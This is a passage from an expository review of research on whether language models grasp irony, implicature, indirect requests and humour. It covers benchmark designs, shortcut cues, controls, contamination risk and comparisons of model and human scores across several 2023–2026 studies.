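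A reader can find the answer by reasoning about what the father thinks and wants. The father can hear the fighting, which parents usually dislike, so he probably does not find the car pleasant. He can also expect the children to realise this, so he is not trying to convince them that he is enjoying himself. He more likely wants them to know that he has had enough.

But the reader could also use a simple rule about sentiment. The story describes something bad and the remark is cheerful, and when the two clash like this, the rule is to choose the option that is negative about the event. Only the correct answer is negative, so the reader can find it without considering what the father hears, likes or expects the children to know.

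The rule also works in reverse. In another item, which Cao and colleagues reproduce, John finishes a race far ahead of everyone else, and his friend laughs and tells him, "You are so slow!" The event is good and the remark is bad, so the rule leads to the only positive option, that John is an outstanding runner. The rule isn't enough for the item about the "sharp" student, where two options are negative, one about the student and one about the fairness of the exam. A reader also has to know that "sharp" can mean clever.

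Changing the story could separate the two explanations. For example, the father could be wearing headphones and looking at the sea, unaware of the fighting. The sentiment rule would still give the answer that he is annoyed, but a reader who thought about the father would conclude that he is enjoying the trip. Hu and colleagues didn't test the models on such changes.

### What the models got right

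The three models with fewer than a billion parameters (GPT-2, the smaller Flan-T5 and text-ada-001) did no better than guessing. The three strongest models (the larger Tk-Instruct, the larger Flan-T5 and text-davinci-002) beat guessing on every phenomenon, except that Tk-Instruct did not on the conversational maxims. In some cases these three came close to human accuracy.

Accuracy rose sharply above a billion parameters, but the kind of training seems to matter too, since the larger Flan-T5 did better than the Tk-Instruct model of the same size. The only base model was also the smallest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its size from the effect of its not being tuned. Every model that succeeded had been tuned, which makes it harder to credit the success to text prediction alone.

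The models did worst on humour, irony and the conversational maxims. The humour scores are rough because there were only about 25 jokes, so the margin of error could be as large as 20 percentage points either way. Presenting each joke in five orders does not help much, since the jokes are still the same. The three strongest models still did significantly better than the 20% expected from guessing, but small differences between phenomena mean little. The weakness was temporary, since Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, correctly answered all 20 of the joke items that Cao and colleagues kept.

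Hu and colleagues point out that all three phenomena involve a violated expectation. A punchline departs from the ordinary course of a story, an ironic speaker says the opposite of what they believe, and the speakers in the maxims items break a rule of conversation. They suggest that the models may not represent some of people's social expectations. This is plausible, but metaphor doesn't fit the explanation well. On Grice's theory, someone who calls investors squirrels also breaks a rule, by saying something obviously false, yet the models did better on metaphors.

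The results only partly fit the idea that the models did badly on these phenomena because they lacked theory of mind. Irony fits, since psychologists often describe it as depending heavily on perspective-taking. Humour fits less well, since the joke about the pie mainly requires knowing that cutting it into more pieces does not make it bigger. White lies are also a problem for this explanation. A lie is an attempt to give someone a false belief, so a system without theory of mind should find lies especially difficult, but they were not among the three weakest phenomena.

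### Why the choice of wrong answer matters

Accuracy alone does not distinguish a model that misses the irony from one that misses the point of the sentence altogether. If a model chooses the option about air conditioning to explain the father's remark, it may only have connected "pleasant" with cool air. If it chooses the option that he enjoys the fighting, it has at least linked the remark to the situation and may have understood the sentence literally.

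People mostly chose the correct answer, sometimes chose the literal one and rarely chose a distractor. The model text-davinci-002 showed a similar pattern but put more weight on the literal option. The larger Flan-T5 and Tk-Instruct models also put most of their probability on the correct and literal options, though their overall pattern looked less like people's.

The smaller Flan-T5 did no better than chance, but its answers were not random, because it tended to choose the literal interpretation. GPT-2 and text-ada-001 also scored at chance, but showed no such tendency. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the smaller Flan-T5 was picking up something about the sentences, though not what the speakers meant.

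Hu and colleagues compared how often people chose each option with the average probability that models gave it. Suppose a model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the literal option 0.3 on every item. Its accuracy would be 100%, because the correct answer always has the highest probability, but the comparison would show only 60% for the correct answer. A group of people with the same 60% would have chosen a wrong answer 40% of the time. The models' extra weight on the literal option may therefore partly reflect uncertainty rather than wrong answers.

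Cao and colleagues later tested eight newer models on the same items and found the same tendency in the models' actual choices. They report that 79% of the errors on the English items were literal, as were more than 84% of those on irony and indirect requests. If a model chose at random among three wrong options, only one of them literal, about 33% of its errors would be literal.

Hu and colleagues take the literal errors as a sign that the models have the basic language processing that pragmatic comprehension requires. Cao and colleagues suggest instead that the models choose literal options because these tend to be close in meaning to the remark and so stand out. Some of the sample items support this. In one, Henry says "Reading", and the literal option is that he has been reading for some time. In the metaphor item, one literal option repeats "investors", "nuts" and "squirrels". A model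 that relied on overlap with the remark would often choose such options.

Word overlap cannot explain everything, however. The white-lie item also has a distractor that contains the word "reading" (Henry does not want to offend his mother by not reading the books she gave him), and models rarely chose distractors of this kind. In the indirect-request item, the correct answer repeats "garbage" from the story and "out" from the question, while the literal option, that Nate's wife wants to know his plans, repeats neither. Literal errors are therefore good evidence against the simplest kind of word matching, but they do not show that the model understood the sentence and then failed at a separate pragmatic step.

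### Removing the story

To find out how much the answers depended on context, Hu and colleagues removed the stories and kept only the remark, the question and the options. In the metaphor item, for example, readers saw that Bob said, "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts," but not that he was talking about an investment company. The researchers tested the three strongest models and 30 new participants, each of whom answered 105 questions online. They left out humour and coherence because removing the stories would have left nothing to ask about.

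People and models showed a similar pattern. Accuracy fell most for irony, followed by white lies and the conversational maxims, and less for indirect requests and metaphors.

This makes sense because some remarks depend on the story more than others. Without the fighting children, "It is so pleasant here" is most likely sincere, and without Henry's story, nothing suggests that he is lying about having been reading. By contrast, a reader can work out a metaphor about squirrels from general knowledge of squirrels and investors. Hu and colleagues suggest that some indirect requests, such as "I am getting cold", are conventional enough to understand without much help from the story. That agrees with Morgan's idea that some expressions come with a customary use.

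The test shows that the strongest models used the stories rather than just choosing whichever option sounded most like an answer to a pragmatics question, but it does not show that they used the stories the way people did. Removing the story takes away both the father's reasons for being annoyed and the bad event that clashes with his cheerful remark. A reader who thinks about the father and a reader who follows the sentiment rule would therefore both do much worse.

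Another useful test would be to remove the remark and leave only the options. In the sample items printed in Hu et al. and Cao et al., "does not want" appears in five correct answers and two wrong ones. For example, Jane does not want to discuss the man, and Henry does not want to get into trouble. These few items cannot show whether the pattern holds across the whole set. If it does, a model could gain some accuracy by learning that people in such stories usually want to avoid something.

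### Scrambling the story

In another test with the same three models, Hu and colleagues made two versions of each item's story, one with the sentences in random order and one with the words in random order. They left the question and options unchanged.

In one story, Dan is playing in the living room when he brushes against his mother's vase, which falls and breaks. When she comes home and asks what happened, he says, "The dog knocked it over." With the sentences scrambled, the story opens with Dan blaming the dog, and he brushes against the vase only later. A careful reader can still put the events back in order. With the words scrambled, the story begins "to happened Dan", and the grammar no longer shows who brushed against what or who said what to whom.

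The models still did reasonably well on most tasks without the original word order, which weakens the case that they understood the original stories as people do. To work out why Dan blames the dog, a reader who reasons about his intentions needs to know that Dan broke the vase, that he said something else, and that his mother was out at the time. Word order carries most of this information. A model that can find the answer without word order may not have been using it in the intact story either.

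The scrambled version still contains the words "Dan", "mother's", "vase", "breaks" and "dog", which suggest a familiar kind of story in which a child breaks something and blames the pet. One option is that Dan does not want his mother to be angry with him for breaking the vase, which is the usual motive in such stories. The other options are that he finds the vase ugly and wants to get rid of it, that he wants his mother to know he knocked it over, and that he thinks the dog did it. A model that had learned how these stories usually go could choose the right motive without working out what happened in this one.

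But a person could do this too, and Hu and colleagues did not test people on the scrambled items. If people did equally well, the result would mostly show that the items are easy to guess from a few key words, whereas much lower human scores would be stronger evidence that the models rely on cues that people don't normally use. A model might also use the grammar when it is available and fall back on key words when it is not. So the scrambling result shows that the models can manage without much of the story's structure, but not that they ignore it when it is there.

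### Do people and models find the same items hard?

Hu and colleagues also compared which items were difficult for people and for models. For each phenomenon, they correlated the share of people who answered an item correctly with the average probability a model gave to the item's correct answer. A high correlation would mean that the model tended to give the correct answer a lower probability on items that more people got wrong.

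Larger models generally had stronger correlations. The statistically significant correlations were all for indirect requests, irony, conversational maxims and metaphors, except the larger Tk-Instruct model's correlation on coherence.

There was no significant correlation for white lies with any model. This matters because the first version of the paper, from 2022, gave white lies as an example of something models might solve without representing minds. The models may have answered correctly but had trouble with different items than people did. It may also be that most people got nearly every item right, leaving few differences for a correlation to detect. With 20 items, a correlation has to be above about 0.44 to pass the usual significance test, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate relationship.

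Even a strong correlation would not show that people and models use the same process. An item can be hard for both because it contains an unusual expression, has two similar options, or has a doubtful official answer. The remark about the "sharp" student could be hard both for a person who thinks about the teacher's intentions and for a model that relies on sentiment. Hu and colleagues therefore describe the correlations as suggestive evidence that people and models are sensitive to similar linguistic cues.

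### From the results to the claim

The 2022 version concluded that phenomena such as white lies may be solved "without explicit representations of other agents' mental states". In the final version, the phrase is "explicitly constructed representations". The final wording is true of any model that nobody designed to represent minds, but whether the earlier wording is true depends on what the models learned in training, which the experiment did not measure.

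In the 2022 version, Hu and colleagues also called the results an existence proof and said that explicit mentalizing is not necessary to mimic pragmatic behaviour. But such a proof needs a system that gives the right answers and is known to lack theory of mind. Hu and colleagues showed that some models chose the intended meaning much of the time. They looked only at the answers' probabilities, so they could not check whether the models had represented the speakers' mental states.

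The researchers said they were not claiming that the models understood language or reasoned pragmatically in a strong sense. They warned readers not to expect the same behaviour in real applications, and noted that all the items were in English and some reflected Western norms of communication.

Another difficulty is that Floyd and colleagues did not design the items to require theory of mind. Many of them may only require knowledge of social habits, such as that people often change the subject when a question is unwelcome, or that children often deny having broken things. Tsvilodub and colleagues raise the related concern that politeness may be mixed up with many of the phenomena the items are supposed to test. For example, a reader who knew that people avoid saying unpleasant things openly would be partway to answering the latte item without considering anything particular to Jane.

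Sato and colleagues, however, write that answering the white-lie questions correctly requires theory of mind, along with other reasoning skills. Neither view supports the strong version of the claim. A model that passes must have something like theory of mind if the items require it. If they don't, a model can pass without it, but we can infer little from its success about how it would handle utterances whose interpretation depends on what the speaker thinks.

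The test questions ask what a character wanted to convey or why a character responded as they did, and many of the answer options begin with phrases like "She wants" or "He does not want". A model that correctly chooses one of these options has attributed a desire to a character. So calling this pragmatic interpretation without theory of mind has to mean that the process leading to the answer did not involve mental states, even though the answer itself does.

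The test also supplies possible interpretations, which people in conversation have to come up with themselves. When a father says that a car full of fighting children is pleasant, the children have to work out that he is annoyed. A model taking the test only has to recognise this as the best of four explanations, which may be much easier.

Hu and colleagues leave two hypotheses open. The models may have nothing like theory of mind and rely on lower-level cues in the language, such as the clash of sentiment in the irony item, or they may have learned a heuristic version of theory of mind from text. The published conclusion doesn't help us choose between these hypotheses. It is true under both, because even the heuristic version would have been learned rather than constructed.

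The scrambling results fit somewhat better with the hypothesis that models use lower-level cues, because a model that tracked each character's situation should need to know who did what. But a rough heuristic about minds might also work on scrambled text. A model could have learned that children who break things tend to fear their parents' anger, and could apply this whenever a child, a parent and a broken object appear together, without working out what Dan in particular believed.

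Henry's story comes closer than most of the sample items to depending on a particular belief. His answer works as a lie only because his mother did not see him watching television. If she had been standing in the doorway, and he knew it, "Reading" would more likely be a joke. A model that had learned only that children with textbooks and televisions lie about studying would give the same answer in both cases. Hu and colleagues presented only the version in which the mother comes in afterwards, where the learned pattern and reasoning about Henry's mother lead to the same option.

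## How reliably newer models choose the intended meaning

The best models of 2026 get nearly all the short stories from the 2023 experiment right, including those testing humour, irony and conversational maxims, where earlier models did worst. Scores are lower on dialogue from phone calls and television scripts. Some of the tests also let a model choose the right answer without interpreting what the speaker said, and this flaw matters more than any single score.

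As recently as 2024, models were clearly behind people. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from the time of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on 28,000 multiple-choice items in 14 tasks. The models were moderately good at telling whether an answer was direct or indirect, but all except the largest Llama 2 chat model struggled to work out what the indirect answers meant. Human raters, who answered 100 items from each task, did better overall and were more consistent across tasks.

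Tests published in 2026 include models as recent as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026. Companies have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

### Short stories and television dialogue

Cao and colleagues tested eight models on the 2023 stories in English and in Chinese versions with Chinese names and idioms. They also wrote questions about dialogue from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* (English) and *My Own Swordsman* (Chinese), and gave them to ten native speakers of each language. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the models and for people, with English first and Chinese second.

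| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: white lies | 100 / 95 | 93 / 95 | 90 / 67 | – |
| Stories: indirect requests | 97 / 100 | 93 / 98 | 95 / 83 | – |
| Stories: metaphor | 98 / 90 | 90 / 88 | 78 / 72 | – |
| Stories: irony | 97 / 96 | 80 / 81 | 65 / 63 | – |
| Stories: maxims | 98 / 92 | 85 / 85 | 75 / 50 | – |
| Stories: humour | 100 / 100 | 93 / 88 | 63 / 50 | – |
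| Dialogue: irony | 95 / 95 | 85 / 78 | 48 / 35 | 85 / 90 |
| Dialogue: maxims | 87 / 90 | 65 / 88 | 47 / 23 | 79 / 91 |
| Dialogue: humour | 78 / 85 | 62 / 78 | 27 / 10 | 66 / 66.5 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash has no obvious weakness on the stories, but some other recent models do. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still misses about a third of the ironic remarks. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, got 23% of the English jokes right, compared with 20% for guessing. Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised written reasoning in the models that offer it, so some of these scores may be lower than they would be in ordinary use.

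Averaged over humour, irony and maxims, all eight models did worse on the dialogue than on the stories. One of the ironic exchanges suggests a reason. Alex asks Ben, who has a stiff neck, whether he has considered massage. Ben says he has and adds, "I relish the thought of a stranger covering my body with oil". In the 2023 story about the fighting children, a reader could notice that a cheerful remark clashed with a bad event. Here the only bad event is the stiff neck, which would make a massage welcome. The reader has to notice that Ben's description makes massage sound unpleasant.

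Results on the jokes are harder to interpret, because the correct ending is simply the one the scriptwriters wrote. In one joke, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, and Daniel tells him to look on the bright side. The correct ending is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." Native English speakers chose the scripted endings only 66% of the time, so a wrong answer may reflect a different sense of humour.

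Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than the English speakers on all three kinds of dialogue. It also scored higher than the Chinese speakers on humour and irony, and came within a point of them on maxims. Each kind has 20 items, so one item is worth five points, and these comparisons show little more than that the model is roughly at the level of these small groups.

A simpler test used 718 pairs of a question and an indirect reply, such as "Are you a morning person?" and "I'm more of a night owl." The model only had to say whether the reply meant yes or no. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 86% right in English and 89% in Chinese. In English, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B scored 75% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66%, although DeepSeek's model was far better at the stories. Guessing would score 50%, and a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" could affect the order, so a ranking from this test alone would be misleading.

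### English, Chinese and Korean

The four models that Cao and colleagues class as English in origin averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese across all tasks, while the four Chinese models averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. Cao and colleagues suggest that the languages in the training data may explain this, since only about 8% of the data for the Llama 3 models was multilingual. But three of the four English-origin models are Llamas, and the fourth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 93% in both languages. The pattern held when the researchers left out each model in turn, but the English-origin group always included at least two Llamas, so the result may reflect the Llama models more than where a company is based.

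*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models from 2023 and 2024 with 52 people on 120 Korean utterances, each of which appears in two stories. For example, in one story Younghee asks her husband about the weather, and he informs her that it's nice outside. In the other, he has spent the whole day on the sofa, and she tells him that it's nice outside to suggest going out.

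Claude 3 Opus scored 71.9% and GPT-4 71.4%, against 77.6% for people. These two models look equal until one separates the two kinds of story:

| | Direct use | Indirect use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 58% |
| Mistral Medium | 88% | 46% |
| People | 75% | 80% |

A model that always chose the direct reading would get every direct story right and every indirect one wrong, and score 50% overall. GPT-4 and Mistral Medium lean toward the direct reading, while Claude 3 Opus, like the people, does slightly better on the indirect uses. An average score can therefore hide whether a model is adjusting to the context or mostly giving one kind of answer.

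The official answers are not always reliable. In one item, a restaurant employee tells customers queuing outside, "It's sold out." Koo and colleagues count this as a suggestion to eat somewhere else, but all 52 people and all 12 models took it as information, so the official answer is probably wrong. In an item closer to the cold room example, a speaker points to an air conditioner and says, "It's too cold," and 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models took this as a request.

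Koo and colleagues also had four models explain the utterances in their own words, and human graders scored the explanations. Claude 3 Opus received 90 out of 100 and the Korean model Solar 86, much more than they scored on the multiple-choice version. (The abstract gives 65 for Claude 3 Opus, which doesn't match the results.) The graders gave three points out of five to an explanation that got only the literal meaning right, so a model could do fairly well while missing the speaker's intention. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models understood more without answer options.

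### One question, several contexts

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, took the idea of fixed wording further. They started with 300 everyday questions and had GPT-4o invent several situations in which each question would convey something different. In one item, a timid guest speaks to a host who is sitting beside an open, drafty window and asks, "Don't you feel cold?" The options are:

- You should put on a jacket.
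- That was a cruel thing to do.
- Please close the window. (correct)
- I'm offering to turn on the heater.
- I would like to know whether you feel cold.

Each wrong option would suit the same question in some other situation, so a model that has only learned what "Don't you feel cold?" usually conveys will fail when the situation changes. A model could still take a shortcut by matching the options to the description. In this item, for example, the word "window" appears in both the description and the correct answer.

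On 400 difficult items, OpenAI's o3 was right 67% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. The human average was 88%. GPT-4o also scored 62% on these items, according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives its score as 76%. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set of 819 items.

Arai and Ren's selection of items makes the gap between people and models on the difficult ones look larger. They kept an item only if at least four of five annotators picked the same meaning. If the human average comes from those same annotators, it could not have been lower than 80%. They then selected the difficult items partly because people and models disagreed on them, or because people disagreed with the meaning GPT-4o had intended. Selecting items this way is good for finding where models go wrong, but models are bound to score lower on them than on a fair sample.

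Two errors show how models' interpretations differed from people's. In one item, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older sibling asks confidently, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model took it to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another item, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression for the volume to be turned down. People chose the simple request, but a model chose an apology for not having considered the child's love of music.

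Unlike the literal errors that Cao and colleagues found, these mistakes come from reading more into the text than people would, by giving too much weight to "confidently" or "sheepish". So models can err in either direction, and a test whose only tempting wrong answer is literal will mostly reveal literal errors.

### Implied meanings that a speaker takes back

A speaker can cancel an implicature, so a listener who understands one should also notice when the speaker withdraws it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, built the ImplicatureX dataset to test whether models do both. In their opening example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This suggests that Bo could buy them. If Aya adds, "Though they must have gotten around to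 it by now", the suggestion mostly disappears.

The dataset has 271 items of four kinds:

- 46 scalar implicatures from recorded telephone conversations, all from "some" to "not all"
- 31 implied causal links between sentences in newspaper articles
- 144 synthetic conversational implicatures, which are short invented exchanges like Aya and Bo's
- 50 naturally occurring conversational implicatures, also from telephone conversations

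In one of the natural examples, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", which is meant to imply that they play golf near home. A remark that the house is, unfortunately, taking up time cancels that implication.

The model reads the exchange and a statement of the implied meaning, then answers "True" or "False". Let b be the implied meaning, c the context, u the remark and v the later remark that cancels it. A model recognises the implicature if

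P(b | c, u) > P(not b | c, u)

and recognises the cancellation if

P(b | c, u, v) < P(b | c, u).

The combined score is the share of items on which a model passes both tests. A model that lowers its probability for the implied meaning from 0.7 to 0.6 passes both, even though 0.6 still makes that meaning more likely than not. A model that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1 passes only the second.

The main results cover the largest and most recent model of each family. "Thinking" means that the model wrote out reasoning before answering.

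| Test | Best of these models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 0.91 |
| Recognition, natural | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.78 |
| Recognition plus cancellation, synthetic | 0.76 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) | 0.90 |
| Recognition plus cancellation, natural | 0.40 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) | 0.72 |

On the other two kinds of item, the best models matched people at recognition. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, got all the scalar implicatures right, as people did, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.94 on the newspaper items, compared with 0.90 for people. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models fall short of people mainly in natural conversation.

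Some smaller and older models did better than those in the table. Qwen 3 4B recognised 0.78 of the natural implicatures, the same as the human score, and Gemma 3 4B had a combined score of 0.54 on them. Llama 3.1 70B had combined scores of 0.79 on the synthetic items and 0.46 on the natural ones. It would be surprising if a four-billion-parameter model understood telephone conversations better than GPT-5.4, which is a reason to examine what the scores measure.

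### The same test without the conversation

As a control, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the context and the remark, leaving only the implied meaning, such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax". They reworded the question to ask whether this was true as far as the model knew. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B answered "True" to every scalar item, which gave them perfect scores.

The models could not have interpreted a speaker's remark, because there was none. The likely explanation is that the statements are plausible on their own. Few things are true of all places, so "some, but not all" is probably true of tax, as it would be of most other subjects. "True" is also the right answer to all 271 recognition items, so a model that always said "True" would get full marks.

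When the same models see the conversation and again answer "True", they may have worked out that a speaker who says "some" means "not all", or they may just find the statement believable. Either would produce the same score. Given the perfect scores in the control, a correct answer on these items is no evidence that the models interpret "some", although they may do so.

Removing the conversation had very different effects on other models and items:

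| Model | Synthetic, full | Synthetic, nothing shown | Natural, full | Natural, nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Gemma 3 4B scored higher without the conversation, probably because it tends to accept any statement it is given. Llama 3.3 70B, the best large model on the natural items, scored 0.60 on them with the conversation and 0.64 without it, so its lead there is weak evidence of understanding. The clearest contrast is GPT-5.4 Thinking, which tended to reject the statements when given them alone. Adding the conversation nearly doubled its score on the synthetic items and more than doubled it on the natural ones. This is good evidence that it used what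 the speakers said, even though it still scored lower than Llama on the natural items.

Most models scored below 0.5 on the natural items, which Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues describe as worse than random. But "True" is always correct here, so a low score only shows that a model often rejected the proposed meaning. That can be reasonable, since people who live close to a golf course don't necessarily play golf. A fairer recognition test would include as many meanings the speaker did not imply as ones they did, so that accepting everything would earn only 50%.

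The cancellation test is less vulnerable to a fixed preference for "True", because that preference would not make the implied meaning less likely after the second remark. Still, a model's confidence might drop whenever the speaker says anything more. The researchers also tried remarks that support the implied meaning, such as Aya suggesting that Bo go over and ask. For Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic items, the probability of the implied meaning fell after 81% of the cancelling remarks, as it should, but rose after only 26% of the supporting ones. In some of the cases where it didn't rise, it may already have been too high to do so. In others, the extra sentence may have lowered it regardless of content, which would make the 81% less impressive.

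### How large the gap with people is

The human figures in this study are higher than a typical person's would be, partly because they combine several people's judgements. Five people rated each version of an item on a seven-point scale, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues averaged their ratings before deciding whether "people" had recognised the implicature. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, whereas each model was scored on its own answers. As a rough guide, if five people each had a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time.

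The threshold for counting an implicature as recognised also differed between models and people. A model had to assign a higher probability to "True" than to "False". For people, the researchers standardised each rating by subtracting that person's average and dividing by how much their ratings varied, and an implicature counted as recognised if the average result was above zero. Half the test items each person rated contained a cancelling remark, which lowered that person's average. Someone whose average was 3.8 could rate an implicature 4, the middle of the scale, and that rating would still count towards recognition.

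People also practiced on six examples before the main task. If they rated an implicature as unlikely, or a cancelled one as likely, they were asked to try again. The models received no worked examples.

The small number of natural items is another limitation. With 50 items, scores of 0.60 and 0.78 mean 30 and 39 correct answers, each with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. A difference of nine items is only about large enough to rule out chance. The combined scores, 20 correct answers against 36, differ by more than sampling error can easily explain, though the different thresholds may account for part of that gap. Two linguists who checked a first batch of 53 items agreed 85% of the time on whether the implicature was plausible, so some items are debatable.

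The method probably underestimates how well GPT-5.4 recognises cancellations. The researchers could read exact probabilities from the open models, so a drop from 0.010 to 0.009 counted as a success. They could not do this with OpenAI's models, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If GPT-5.4 Thinking said "False" all ten times before the cancellation, its estimated probability of accepting the implied meaning was already zero and could not fall. It recognised only 44% of the natural implicatures, so this may have happened often. Its cancellation score on them was 0.36, and only 0.50 when the speaker explicitly denied the implied meaning. The low scores more likely reflect this limit in the measure than a failure to understand a plain denial.

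A similar problem affects the conclusion that models are better at keeping a belief than at changing one. To pass the test of keeping a belief, a model only has to stay on the same side of 50% after an irrelevant remark. Qwen 3 0.6B, a tiny model that preferred "False" for every implicature, passed it every time.

The study indicates that natural conversation is harder than invented exchanges for both models and people. Performance probably drops more for models, but exactly how much more is uncertain.

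### Recognising and producing

In all these tests, a model judges a meaning or chooses one from a list. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, examined whether models that judge language well can also produce it well. Two of their three tasks concern presuppositions, which are assumptions that an utterance takes for granted, and none tests irony or implicature. For example, "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king. A good listener can tell that "There is no king of France" corrects this assumption, while a good speaker has to notice the problem and give the correction.

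On German questions with false political assumptions, GPT-4o judged 63% of answers correctly but corrected the assumption in only 38% of its own answers. On a second set of such questions, it corrected the assumption in 84% of its own answers and judged 78% of answers correctly. Mistral 7B, a small model, was much worse at correcting than at judging on both sets.

Another task tested whether models choose a word that presupposes enough, such as "the" rather than "a" before "sun", since there is only one sun. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word when filling a gap, but scored 86% and 82% when judging finished sentences. GPT-4o was better at judging sentences (92%) than at filling gaps (67%). Doing well at one therefore doesn't reliably predict doing well at the other. If the same is true of irony and indirect requests, a model that scores well at choosing the father's meaning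 in the story about the car might still not reply sensibly to him.

In the third task, logical deduction, the scoring method distorted a result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% when judging whether conclusions followed, though guessing on such true-or-false questions would score about 50%. The model mostly ignored the instruction to reply in a fixed format, and the scoring program could read only about 5% of its replies. The score therefore measures how well the model followed the format rather than how well it judged the conclusions. Sieker and Zarrieß warn readers to interpret such cases with caution.

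### Option order, surface cues and familiar items

Researchers can detect some of the other problems. To check whether models favor certain positions, Sravanthi and colleagues repeated questions with the options in different orders and measured how often each model gave its most frequent answer. If a model chooses the same answer in all six possible orders of three options, its agreement is 100%. If it always chooses the first option listed, it chooses each answer in two orders, and its agreement is 33%. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues presented "True" and "False" in both orders and averaged the results. Cao and colleagues tried three wordings of their basic instructions, and average accuracy varied by less than 0.3 percentage points, so their main results don't depend on one particular wording.

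Cues within the items are harder to remove. One metaphor in the set describes a couple's children as "pieces of taffy", and the right answer is that they always stick together. A reader who knows that taffy is sticky can connect it with the word "stick" and choose that answer with little else to go on. Two of the wrong options, that the children are sweet candy and that they eat too many candies, attract a reader who associates taffy with sweets. In such items, word association can lead to either a right or a wrong answer. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that overlap between words influences models' answers, including a 2025 paper by Elisa Sanchez-Bayona and Rodrigo Agerri, *Metaphor and Large Language Models: When Surface Features Matter More Than Deep Understanding*.

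The test items may also have been in the models' training data. The English stories that Gemini 3.5 Flash handles well have been online since 2023, and several papers have reprinted some of them with the answers. The model averaged 95% on the Chinese versions, so it doesn't need the exact English wording. But this doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model could still recognise a familiar plot with the names changed.

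Models may also have memorised the answers to the sitcom items, because transcripts of the shows are online and the correct endings are the original punchlines. Cao and colleagues replaced the characters' names to make the source harder to recognise. The lower scores on dialogue suggest that most models were not simply recalling the scripts, but this is less certain for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored higher than people at choosing the original punchline.

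Newly written test material reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took their synthetic exchanges from earlier tests, including the one from 2023, but wrote the cancelling remarks themselves. On those remarks, Qwen 3 32B Thinking scored 0.95, close to the human score of 0.97. The remarks did not exist when the model's developers trained it, so memorisation is not a good explanation for that result.

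### People take shortcuts too

People also use their knowledge of what speakers usually mean, so it would be unfair to call every use of such cues cheating only when a model does it. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, describe experiments in which people judged sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" without any context. The sentence is literally true, since all elephants are mammals, but more people judged it false than true. They had apparently read "some" as "some but not all", even with no speaker or conversation to consider.

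Two early models, BERT and GPT-2, showed a similar preference. Cho and Kim took 198 sentences with "some", such as "Some information should be secret", and compared the models' internal representations of each sentence with those of a "not all" version and a "possibly all" version. The "not all" version was closer for 170 sentences in BERT and 145 in GPT-2. This makes the perfect scores in the control less surprising, because it suggests that a preference for "not all" can arise from ordinary text even in a model that is tiny by current standards. The comparison is crude, however, because the similarity could partly reflect how natural "possibly all" sounds.

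People also make mistakes similar to those of models. On the ironic English dialogue, 45% of people's errors were literal interpretations, compared with 54% of models' errors. The difference was much larger in Chinese, at 15% for people and 76% for models, but the Chinese speakers made only 20 errors on irony, three of them literal.

The reply weakens the argument that models lack something all human listeners use because they rely on these shortcuts. If a person can tell from habit that "some" means "not all", a model that does the same isn't obviously doing anything inferior. The reply is less effective as a defence of the scores, because people can drop the habit when it doesn't fit the conversation. Cho and Kim report a study in which people responded differently to "I folded some sweaters" depending on whether the question before it was about "all" or "any" sweaters. In their own experiment,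 a similar change of question had a small effect on GPT-2 and no detectable effect on BERT.

Most items in these tests don't require a model to drop the habit, so a model that can't drop it can still score well.

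## What tuning and written reasoning add

Nearly all the models that do well on these tests have been tuned, so it is hard to credit their success to text prediction alone. Hu and colleagues say they did not design their experiment to separate the contributions of different kinds of training.

### What each stage of training teaches

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. No labels mark which interpretation of a remark is the intended one, so the model can learn about intentions only from what writers happen to put nearby, such as a character responding to the remark by closing a window.

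In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of prompts and good responses. It is still predicting text, but people have chosen that text to show how an assistant should behave. If the prompt is "Can you recommend a film?" and the example response names one, the model learns directly that this kind of question is a request.

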